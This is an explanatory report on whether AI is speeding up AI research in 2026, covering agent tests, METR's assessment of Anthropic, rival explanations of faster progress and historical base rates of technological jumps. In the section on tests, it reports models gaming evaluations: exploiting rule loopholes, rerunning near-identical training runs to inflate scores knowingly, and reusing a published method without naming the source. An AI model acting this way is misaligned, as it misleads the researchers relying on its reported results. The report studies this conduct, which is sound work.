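AI systems that do research also need chips. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, coding agents for some of the heaviest users among AI researchers cost up to $23,000 a day. At that rate, one person's agents would cost about $5.8 million over 250 working days. Cunningham and colleagues list the compute used by automated researchers as a possible separate bottleneck, since chips running them can't run experiments at the same time.

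Training also takes time. If each generation of models needs months of pretraining before it can help build the next, even unlimited labour won't produce a new generation every week. Eth and Davidson answer that developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. With a 30-fold gain, they could finish training in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective compute. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, all the runs together fit into 20 months. At 75%, they fit into eight. Efficiency used to shorten runs can't also make the models better, so *r* has to stay above 1 after subtracting the gains used for speed. Davidson has estimated that retraining would make the period between full automation and superhuman AI one to three times as long.

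### Tests of AI on AI research

AI does best in research when a computer can score every attempt. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an agent that worked for about two days on nanochat, Karpathy's small language model. It tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, none of which Karpathy had found by hand. Together they made training to GPT-2's level about 11% faster. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports a July 2026 test in which Claude Fable beat the human record for training a small image-recognition network by 7.6%, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 failed to improve on it. Fable also exploited loopholes in the rules, so people had to regrade its work to find out how much of the gain was real.

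Inventing a new method is harder. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether models could match a recent human invention they had never seen, a technique in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time, a strong existing method to improve on, and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower, and correcting for that reduced the figure to 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

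Both models also inflated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores, although their reasoning showed they knew this would make even a useless method look better by chance. Fable 5 wrote that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A human researcher would have to check all such work, so it would save less time.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, were probably trained on the human paper. Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the published method, without mentioning its source. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but stopped after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original, so implementing a known idea was also an obstacle. However, the test covers only one invention in one area, and Owen and Bye think models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

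In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set a much more open goal. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, one on the personas that language models adopt and one on detecting when a model's data have changed. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional GPU time to answer each question and write up the results. The papers' original authors then reviewed the agent's work as they would for a leading conference and scored it 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

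The agents handled the engineering without help, fixing broken GPU environments, running hundreds of experiments and producing complete papers. Nine of the eleven colleagues who had made a prediction about this expected the agents to get stuck on errors. The agents' initial ideas were also sensible and resembled the human authors' first approaches.

When those ideas failed, the agents abandoned them after small, weak tests and settled on less interesting claims. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the same flaws that the human experts later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

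Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures. The sample is still tiny, the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and some members of the core team had already said that runaway self-improvement was unlikely. The team also could not test Anthropic's strongest models on this work. But the reviews were so negative that reviewer bias probably doesn't explain the result.

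Inside the companies, AI's usefulness varies widely by task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) covers the company's own researchers. According to Udinmwen, it found that agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help and succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs trained models. OpenAI says people are still central to AI development. In September, OpenAI had warned in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that bottlenecks would probably keep the overall pace of research behind its measures of AI use.

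These success rates are far too low for a tenfold uplift. If a researcher spends equal time on the three kinds of work, agents remove the human time whenever they succeed, and checking takes no time, people still have to do 21% of the first kind, 54% of the second and 75% of the third. That is half of the total, so research goes twice as fast. A tenfold uplift would require AI to remove 90% of the human time.

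The real uplift could be higher. Agents can run experiments that wouldn't have been worth a person's time, researchers can shift towards work that agents do well, and Anthropic's internal models may be better than the ones tested. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that much of the progress at leading companies may come from improving measurable scores, where agents are strong, rather than from open-ended research. If so, a company could get a large uplift even from systems that can't write a good paper.

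The human share also affects how suddenly the uplift can change. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models two effects of better AI separately: more research work from each chip, and fewer tasks that only people can do. The second effect grows as automation nears completion. Researchers work twice as fast when AI removes half of the human time, ten times as fast at 90%, twenty times at 95% and a hundred times at 99%. Steady progress on the last tasks could therefore sharply raise labour uplift. But with experiment compute fixed and a σ of 0.5, a hundredfold uplift would only double research input.

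## Competing explanations of the faster gains of 2026

Two trends in AI progress sped up within a few months of each other. From October 2025, Anthropic's models gained points on the company's internal index, AECI, about twice as fast as before. In early 2026, the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models began falling about seven times as fast as before. The changes occurred at different companies and on different measures, so they may have different causes.

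### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published its assessment on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free tokens.

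METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try Anthropic's unreleased models. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR could still place those models on a timeline by using the day each became available to most employees.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising. Anthropic's AECI scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the same scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

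METR also guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace rose to 1.9 times its old level and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace would have reached about 1.2 times that level without AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks that factors other than AI probably played a larger role in late 2025.

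Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit. Anthropic said the redacted information could help other developers move faster. It had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even a reader with full access might not reach the same figure.

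Anthropic's own estimates of the speedup from AI had been close to a factor of two for months. In August, it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Whether the speedup reaches two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, provided that AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models of 15 July had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though it agrees that the risk of a catastrophe from them was low.

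### The two loss curves

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's chart, which goes back to GPT-3.5. The lines meet in February 2026, when the yearly fall in loss increases from 0.022 to 0.156. At a loss of 0.9, a model gives the correct next token an average probability (geometric mean) of about 41%. A year at the old rate would raise that to 41.6%, and a year at the new rate would raise it to 47.5%. The fit leaves out an unreleased model with an even lower loss.

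Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own curve, on which loss also falls over time. But from June 2024 to February 2025, AECI scores rose by 15 to 16 points a year across the three Claude Sonnet models, even though all three had the same loss. That was about Anthropic's usual pace before the speed-up. AECI could speed up without any change in pretraining, and a sudden improvement in pretraining could take a while to show up in benchmark scores.

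### AI doing the research

If AI labour caused the speed-up, progress should be fastest in the parts of research where agents are most useful, and it should get faster as a company's internal models improve. Other companies with equally good agents should speed up too.

METR's conclusion carries some weight because it was unexpected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. One Anthropic researcher told METR that writing code was no longer a bottleneck, and that only ideas and compute were.

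However, doubling the overall pace would take a labour uplift of perhaps tenfold, which is hard to reconcile with how often agents still fail at research tasks. The Anthropic staff whom METR quotes also disagree about the cause. Two of the eleven mentioned hiring, one of them as the biggest factor, according to *dprkay's Shortform* (2026). Another favoured a non-AI explanation that Anthropic redacted. Hiring can explain an acceleration only if research staff grew faster than before, because the old trend already included steady staff growth.

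The timing does not easily fit METR's account. The slope changed in October 2025, when METR thinks other factors mattered more than AI, and a single straight line fits the scores since then. If AI accounts for 80% of the speed-up now, either the original causes faded as AI's contribution grew, or the pace rose in two steps that the data are too noisy to separate. dprkay favours two steps, with Anthropic moving at about 1.5 times its old pace for much of 2026 and reaching about twice its old pace only recently.

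### More compute for experiments

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but that leaves the compute Anthropic uses for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, starts from a formula that Greenblatt proposed:

$$\text{software progress} \propto L^{0.55} R^{0.45}$$

*L* is research labour, whether human or AI, and *R* is the compute used for research. Suppose AI doubles the amount of work that researchers get done. They then have twice as many ideas to test, so the company gains by doubling *R* as well. If it does, progress doubles, with labour contributing a factor of $2^{0.55} = 1.46$ and compute a factor of $2^{0.45} = 1.37$. If the company had kept *R* fixed, AI would have had to multiply researchers' work by 3.5 to double progress.

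When labour and compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a log scale and compute for 45%. Tadepalli applies this split to the 80% that METR attributes to AI. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, puts the result at 44% for AI and 36% for compute, with the other 20% unexplained.

The formula assumes that each extra unit of compute costs the same however much Anthropic uses. In practice, Anthropic has to buy scarce chips or take them from training and from customers. If the cost rises steeply, the company adds less compute and AI accounts for more of the gains. But for AI's share to reach 80%, the cost of an extra unit would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling of compute. Anthropic might also have been slow to move its chips, but it would then have made less than a third of the best adjustment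 after a full year. Tadepalli finds that hard to believe of a company that watches its compute so closely.

METR and Tadepalli may also be answering different questions. If Anthropic added the chips only because AI gave its researchers more to test, neither input would have grown without AI, so AI caused the whole gain. Tadepalli suspects METR counted this way. But if a government capped research compute, AI could raise progress only 1.46-fold in the example instead of doubling it. The second calculation matters more for someone who wants to slow AI research.

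Public spending figures only partly support this explanation, which predicts that Anthropic's research compute rose above its earlier trend after October 2025. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that the company's spending on compute and infrastructure grew from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Fourfold annual growth supports steady progress but not a speed-up. Spending grew at about that pace, or slightly more slowly, between 2025 and the first half of 2026. It rose well above the trend only in the third quarter, when Anthropic spent more than in the whole first half. These totals include the compute used to serve customers, so research compute could have grown faster earlier in the year, but only if research took a rising share of the chips.

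### Reasoning training that came late

nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's speed-up was the one OpenAI had already got from reasoning models in 2024, arriving about a year later. If AI labour had doubled the industry's pace a second time, the best ECI scores would now be rising about four times as fast as before 2024, and they aren't. Instead, each of the two companies doubled its own pace once. Nobody credited coding agents with the first speed-up, because agents were too weak then, so the second one may not need them either.

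Epoch AI has evidence that the 2024 speed-up was strongest where developers had aimed their training. Three of the four measures it tested showed an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models. The exception was WeirdML V2, where a single straight line fitted the results best. Models taking this benchmark get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused reinforcement learning on tasks with such tight limits.

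On this account, Anthropic's pace should stay at its new level, because adopting a method late can speed a company up only once. Late adoption would also explain why the change began before coding agents became very useful. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet could already reason at length in February 2025, when Anthropic was still on its old trend, so the company must have scaled up this training long after first using it. METR also saw how much compute Anthropic used for each kind of training and ruled out faster growth in training compute. Late improvements in RL methods would fit that finding better than a late increase in RL compute.

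### A larger model tier at Anthropic

Anthropic introduced Mythos in 2026 as a tier of models above Opus. If the larger tier explains the change, AECI should show a jump when Mythos Preview appears and the old slope afterwards. Whether it does depends on which models go on the chart. METR, Mowshowitz and dprkay between them tried several versions:

| Models and method | Pace after the change, relative to the old pace |
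|---|---|
| Released Claude models only | About 1, after a jump at Mythos Preview |
| Released and internal Claude models, no jump | 1.9 |
| A jump at Mythos Preview, then a new slope | 1.63 |
| The same, but the new slope starts ten weeks later | 1.69 |
| Claude models below the Mythos tier | About 2.3 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

The larger tier can explain all of the faster gains if only released models are counted. Mowshowitz accepts that this was once a reasonable interpretation, but says the internal models rule it out because they keep improving faster than the old slope. METR rejects a jump alone as the explanation for the same reason.

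A jump combined with a faster trend fits the data well, and dprkay considers it the most natural reading because Mythos Preview was so much better than Opus 4.7, which came out days later. Allowing for the jump lowers the estimated speed-up from a factor of 1.9 to about 1.65, so roughly three quarters of the increase in pace remains.

The models below the Mythos tier are harder to interpret. Their scores have been rising by about 35 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. That difference can't last, because the smaller models would soon overtake the larger ones. dprkay attributes the faster rise to Anthropic now being able to train its smaller models on Mythos's answers, which would make part of their gain a temporary catch-up.

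The figure of 1.4 for all developers weakens any claim that the whole industry has doubled its pace. METR offers two explanations for the gap between this and Anthropic's 1.9. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The gap would also fit nostalgebraist's account, in which Anthropic started slightly behind and caught up.

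### Repaired pretraining at OpenAI

None of this explains why OpenAI's loss began to fall so quickly. gw attributes the fall to the end of OpenAI's two-year pretraining stall and argues that public information supports this. Around March 2026, OpenAI had a model known as Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The fitted lines change slope at about the same time, in February. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and the pretrained model behind GPT-6.2. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months, so OpenAI had time to fix its problems, apply its backlog of improvements and then train on more compute.

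By a rough calculation, the overhang could account for most of the fall in loss between February and October 2026. If half of a loss of 0.9 is reducible and the scaling exponent is 0.05, normal growth in effective compute would have cut the reducible loss by 12% a year. Normal growth here means 12.9-fold a year, from 4.3 times the training compute and methods three times as efficient. Two missed years add up to a fall of about 0.10, which takes eight months at the new rate of 0.156 a year.

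If this explanation is right, the fall in loss should soon slow. Under the same assumptions, it would settle at about 0.04 a year once OpenAI had used up the backlog. If AI research is behind the change, the loss should keep falling at least this fast. The unreleased model's lower loss is weak evidence against an early slowdown, though the model may simply be larger.

gw criticises METR's analysis of the loss data for leaving this explanation out. Its simplicity is attractive, since it needs no new driver at all. Its weak point is still GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained during the supposed stall. The explanation also says nothing about Anthropic. And AI agents may have helped OpenAI to find and fix the faults, in which case the two explanations overlap.

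### Measurement error

The speed-up might also be partly a measurement artefact. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that the philosopher Toby Ord is concerned about this for OpenAI's chart. The article is sceptical, but notes that OpenAI admits its sample of code was small. An unlucky choice of sample would affect all the models similarly, because they all predict the same code. It would be a bigger problem if newer models had trained on more of OpenAI's own code, since they would then predict the sample better without being better in general.

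OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The new tokenizer's vocabulary is about twice as large, so it tends to split the same text into fewer, longer tokens, which raises the average loss per token. If it needs 5% fewer tokens for OpenAI's code and the chart doesn't correct for this, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to 0.859 on the old scale. The change would have hidden an improvement of 0.045, about two years' worth at the measured rate.

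An error of that size would make the old trend look too flat. Correcting for it over the roughly three years before the slope changed would raise the old rate from 0.022 to about 0.036 a year and shrink the speed-up from sevenfold to a little over fourfold. The error can't have caused the speed-up itself, because GPT-4o came out 21 months before it began, but another change in 2026 could have. Larsen and colleagues warn that loss becomes hard to interpret if a company alters its tokenizer or trains its models to do something other than predict the next token.

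dprkay points out that people write new benchmarks in response to better models, and that developers train models in response to benchmarks. Both habits could push AECI scores towards straight lines whatever the true path of progress. AECI's error bars are also wide enough that the change of slope could be noise that happens to match what people expected. METR's confidence interval excludes a ratio of 1 (no speed-up), but the lowest of its alternative analyses gives 1.1. Measurement error could therefore explain much of either speed-up, though it would be a coincidence if it had produced both.

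### Observations that would separate the explanations

The most useful missing chart would plot OpenAI's loss against training compute. More compute explains the fall in loss if the 2026 models lie on the same curve as the older ones, but if they lie below it, OpenAI's methods improved. Under the assumptions above, compute alone would have to grow more than 150-fold to lower the loss by 0.10. The estimated 15-fold increase from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra would produce a little over half of that fall, which suggests that better methods also played a substantial part.

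This chart would not show who found the methods, or when. OpenAI would have to publish when its researchers discovered each major improvement and when they first used it in a large training run. Many discoveries from 2024 and 2025 would support gw. If most dated from 2026, AI research would be a more plausible explanation.

For Anthropic, the key figures are how it divided its chips and how much of its research was done by AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring both regularly and gives a first snapshot of its own, but a history going back to early 2025 would be more helpful. If research compute kept growing at its old rate after October 2025, Tadepalli's explanation would be much weaker.

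Benchmarks that developers have not trained for could help distinguish the effects of AI labour from those of late reasoning training. If AI labour improves pretraining as well as RL, scores on tests such as WeirdML V2 should rise too. If Anthropic's models started improving faster only on the kinds of tasks that RL targets, nostalgebraist's explanation would look more plausible.

Waiting for more AECI scores will be a slow way to test these explanations, because speed-ups of 1.63 and 1.9 differ by only about four points after a year, while the 95% interval for Claude Mythos 5.1 is eleven points wide. Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using each new model for capabilities research won't show which explanation is right. Even if a new model made research 50% faster, the wait would set progress back by only a week, or about half a point. Anthropic could learn more by randomly giving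 some research teams the newest model and others its predecessor, then comparing the improvements they found over several months.

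## How often other technologies have jumped

Two of the explanations for the faster gains of 2026 involve a jump, one from a larger tier of models at Anthropic and the other from a backlog of improvements that OpenAI applied all at once. How surprising such jumps are, and how many more to expect, depends partly on how often other technologies have jumped. Researchers estimate this frequency, or base rate, by collecting past technologies, extending each one's earlier trend, and counting how often a single advance landed far above it.

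### The AI Impacts investigation

The largest such study is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which Katja Grace, Rick Korzekwa and others expanded until 2020. It began with about ninety suggestions. Many came from questions the group asked on Facebook and Quora, and others from searching Google Images for graphs that showed abrupt changes (AI Impacts, 2019). Discover reported that the group also offered $50 to $500 for strong examples. The researchers examined 38 trends in 21 areas, from ship size to particle accelerators, and did not finish investigating about fifty suggestions.

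They measured each new record by how early it came:

$$\text{jump in years} = \frac{\text{progress since the last record}}{\text{earlier progress per year}} - \text{years since the last record}$$

For example, the longest suspension bridge span grew from 176 metres in 1826 to 564 metres in 1929, or 3.8 metres a year. Two years later, the George Washington Bridge in New York beat the record by more than 500 metres. That increase would have taken over 130 years at the old rate but took only two, so the bridge was about 130 years early. Subtracting the years since the previous record ensures that a long pause followed by a catch-up doesn't count as a jump.

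AI Impacts counted jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, and called those of at least a hundred years large. It called a jump "robust" if a researcher judged that the earlier trend was clear enough to make the departure from it convincing.

| | Jumps of 10 years or more | Jumps of 100 years or more | Robust jumps of 100 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number found | 88 | 39 | 14 |
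| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 | 15 | 12 |
| Average per trend | 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

Ten events produced the 14 large, robust jumps, because one event can break several records. The average trend had a 0.1% chance of such a jump each year. Pooling the years of all the trends gives only about 0.02%, mainly because some trends start with thousands of years of poor data.

Large, robust jumps were rare, but they accounted for 14% of all progress in the average trend. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common. AI Impacts' 2018 review of arguments about AGI had called the base rate of jumps extremely low and counted only about five verified jumps of more than ten years' progress.

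### Nuclear weapons and penicillin

The largest of the ten jumps was in explosive power per kilogram. Over roughly a thousand years, the best explosives went from about 0.5 to 2 times the power of TNT, which is two doublings. In 1945, the Fat Man bomb reached about 4,500 times, another 11 doublings, or about 5,600 years of progress at the old pace. With fuller data, AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the jump at around 7,000 years. If the old trend is treated as linear instead of exponential, the jump is about 3 million years. The exact size therefore means little, but there is a jump under any reasonable trend line.

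By contrast, AI Impacts found no clear sign that the first nuclear weapons made explosive power cheaper, let alone suddenly cheaper. In 2014 prices, the energy of a ton of TNT cost about $10,500 from TNT itself, $5,600 from ammonium nitrate, and $16,800 from an early atomic bomb. The atomic figure rises to $111,000 if the cost of the Manhattan Project is spread over the nine bombs produced by the end of the 1946 tests. The finding stands even though the conventional prices are too low for a full comparison, since they cover only the explosive material and not the rest of the bomb.

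The records show no jump in progress against syphilis from penicillin, although the drug looked like a sudden advance. US deaths from syphilis fell by 90% between 1945 and 1967, averaging about 10% a year. Grace reports that the fastest fall came slightly before doctors could have used penicillin widely, and that neither deaths nor cases were ever ten years ahead of their trend. Doctors already had a drug nicknamed the "magic bullet", which seems to have worked about as well for patients who took it. Penicillin was much less unpleasant to take, but there are no good historical figures on how unpleasant treatments were.

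### What the large jumps had in common

| Event | Record | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of a structure | Over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | Size of a ship | About 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
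| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | About 350 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Temperature of a superconductor | 140 |

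Two of these jumps relied on new physics. Nuclear weapons release energy from atomic nuclei, while earlier explosives released chemical energy. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, and physicists believed theory ruled this out above about 30 kelvin until a new family of ceramics did it above 90 kelvin.

The transatlantic flight and the missile had to cross a threshold before they could set any record. In 1903, the Wright brothers' plane flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But a plane needed a range of about 1,600 miles to compete, and by the time one had it, planes were about four times as fast as liners. Sixteen years of gradual progress therefore appeared in the record as a single jump. Grace thinks someone who followed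 the speed and range of rockets could have predicted the missile's jump.

Other jumps were in measures that few people were trying to maximise. Germany wanted to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away, so the Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles high. The previous record was about one mile. The gun was a poor weapon in most other respects. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its cargo holds.

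The same pattern appears across all 38 trends. AI Impacts separated features, such as the size of a ship, from measures of performance at the main task, such as the cotton a worker can clean in a day:

| Type of trend | Trends | Jumps of 10 years or more, per trend | Jumps of 100 years or more, per trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features of products | 16 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Technical features | 8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
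| Performance of products | 6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Other | 8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* offers the explanation that people search hard for improvements in what they care about most, and there are plenty of small ones to find. This fits Christiano's argument that jumps come from neglected ideas. But the investigation didn't measure how much effort went into each trend, and six trends are too few to show that performance rarely jumps.

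Jumps also tended to coincide with sharp changes in the rate of progress. Grace counted 15 trends with at least one such change, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, then began rising by 5.7 kelvin a year. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump is a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

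*Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022) suggests that the two go together because the first version of a technology is usually bad, which leaves many easy improvements. For example, the 1858 transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words and failed within weeks. Nuclear weapons are the clearest exception, because the Manhattan Project needed a usable weapon from the start.

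### Image recognition, chess and Go

The same method applies to AI before language models. In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet competition, in which programs label photographs, and convinced many researchers to switch to neural networks. The best entry had mislabelled 28.2% of the images in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. AlexNet mislabelled 16.4%. The error rate fell by 9.4 percentage points in a year, after falling by 2.4 the year before, which puts AlexNet about three years ahead of the trend.

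Halving a small error rate is probably harder than removing the same number of percentage points from a large one. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* therefore repeated the calculation with the logarithm of the error rate, which gave four years, and with its reciprocal, which gave six. All three figures are based on only one earlier year of progress, so they are too high if 2011 happened to be a slow year.

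Chess has a much longer record. Players and programs have Elo ratings, and someone rated 200 points above an opponent should win about three quarters of the time. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump in the top program's rating between 1984 and 2018 that equalled ten years of progress at the previous rate. The largest jump, in 2008, equalled four years. A strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, appeared then, but the Swedish association that compiles the ratings began using faster computers at the same time, which accounted for part of the jump.

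CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), from a technology policy centre at Princeton, describes the reaction to an earlier post in the series. That post used the steady rise in chess programs' Elo ratings to argue that exponential improvements in computers and algorithms sometimes bring slower than exponential improvement in AI. Some readers objected that a linear rise in Elo is really an exponential rise in quality. They have a point, since every 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. But the choice of measure doesn't affect the size of a jump in years, as long as the analyst uses a linear trend for Elo or an exponential trend for the odds. Readers also complained that the post's graph left out AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that had recently taught itself chess.

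Hardware explains much of the steady rise. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) found that a tenfold increase in computing power is associated with 242 more Elo points in chess and 246 in Go. Chess programs used 38% more computing power each year, which at that rate would account for 34 of the 38 points they gained annually.

AlphaGo beat the European Go champion in 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes the argument that AlphaGo contained very little innovation and still broke the trend in Go. Brundage's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016) attributes much of the gain to hardware. The largest version ran on 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips, reportedly far more than any earlier Go program had used. The smallest ran on 48 processors and one graphics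 chip, and was only slightly better than the best earlier programs. Running the same algorithms on more hardware raised AlphaGo's rating from about 2,200 (amateur) to well over 3,000 (professional).

AlphaGo was a modest advance on equal hardware but a large one on the hardware it actually used. The second comparison matters more for predicting what AI will be able to do, because opponents faced the whole system. Even on that hardware, AlphaGo was not clearly ahead of schedule. In 2011, the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in computer Go and predicted superhuman play within four years, which was one year too early. Progress then slowed, so a forecast made in 2014 would probably have given a later date and made AlphaGo look like a jump.

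### Objections to the base rate

AI Impacts deliberately looked for jumps, so its sample contains too many of them. Its researchers acknowledge this and treat their figures as a loose upper limit. Sempere (2020), in *A prior for technological discontinuities*, tried to avoid the problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. Twelve of them, or 24%, seemed to have had a big jump. Sempere guessed that about a third of these would pass AI Impacts' tests for a large, robust jump. That would be 8% of the sample, compared with 32% of the trends AI Impacts studied. Sempere's sample was broader, but Sempere mostly judged each technology from its Wikipedia article.

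An AI Impacts researcher replied that a broad category such as robotics contains many technologies, so it has more chances to include a jump than a narrow one such as condoms. Sempere checked this and found big jumps in 24% of the broad categories and 24% of the narrow ones.

A more serious problem is that researchers can choose which trend line to use. The Great Eastern was about 400 years early if ship sizes were growing linearly or exponentially. But the Royal Navy's largest ships had followed a steeper curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s, and on that curve the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years early. Korzekwa (2020), in *Description vs simulated prediction*, adds that the right curve may become clear only later. When planes first crossed the Atlantic, it was unclear whether steamship speeds were growing linearly or exponentially. Later voyages showed that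 the growth was linear, which makes the flight look much more surprising now than it would have to a forecaster in 1919.

A reader of Sempere's post argued that, with enough hindsight and variables, a historian can make anything look continuous. The reader proposed asking whether people outside the field had time to react. By that test, the 2026 results in mathematics were sudden even if the models' ability had risen steadily. Sempere replied that the method still finds jumps. Radar went through several versions during the Second World War, but it improved so fast that Sempere counted it as a jump.

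It is also doubtful that AI belongs in the same class as ships and bridges, a problem that data from machine learning avoid. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, studied 1,552 record improvements on 435 benchmarks up to November 2021. Later improvements on a benchmark tended to be smaller than early ones, and their model implies that at most about one new record in fifty is ten times as large as expected. They conclude that sudden large improvements are unlikely but possible. However, no benchmark in the data had more than 14 records, and the data end before ChatGPT's release.

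### Applying the base rate to AI

AI Impacts' rate of 0.1% a year is a reasonable starting point for jumps equal to a century or more of progress at the previous rate, but jumps that large aren't the relevant ones for AI. At 14 ECI points a year, even a ten-year jump would be 140 points, three times the gain from GPT-4o in May 2024 to Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. A jump of one or two years would matter a great deal in AI, but AI Impacts didn't count jumps that small.

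If the best ECI score rises by 14 points a year in eight equal steps, each step is 1.75 points. A step ten times as large would be 17.5 points, or 15 months of progress. If Erdil and Sevilla's figure of one step in fifty applies, such a jump would come roughly once every six years. It should be rarer in practice, because the index averages many benchmarks and they seldom all jump together.

A large jump is more likely in at least one narrow measure than in AI as a whole, because there are so many narrow measures. If 50 independent measures each have a 0.1% annual chance of a hundred-year jump, the probability of at least one such jump within a decade is 39%. The exponent of matrix multiplication has already made a jump of about a thousand years. A low base rate for AI as a whole is therefore no reason to expect smooth progress in every AI capability, including dangerous ones such as hacking.

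Sudden increases in spending may cause jumps less often in future. AlphaGo benefited from a team and a computing budget that earlier Go programs never had. In 2020, another reader of Sempere's post calculated that even a secret trillion-dollar project, 10,000 times the size of the largest AI projects then, would have put AI less than four years ahead. The largest data-centre companies now invest so much that nobody could spend close to 10,000 times as much.

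Sempere put the chance that AI will ever have a large, robust jump at 30%, compared with 8% for technologies in general, but described this as a judgment rather than a calculation. He also noted that such estimates might apply only while humans do the research. The ships in AI Impacts' data did not help design later ships, so the historical rate can't be used to estimate how likely compounding acceleration is.

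## Testing trend lines on past data

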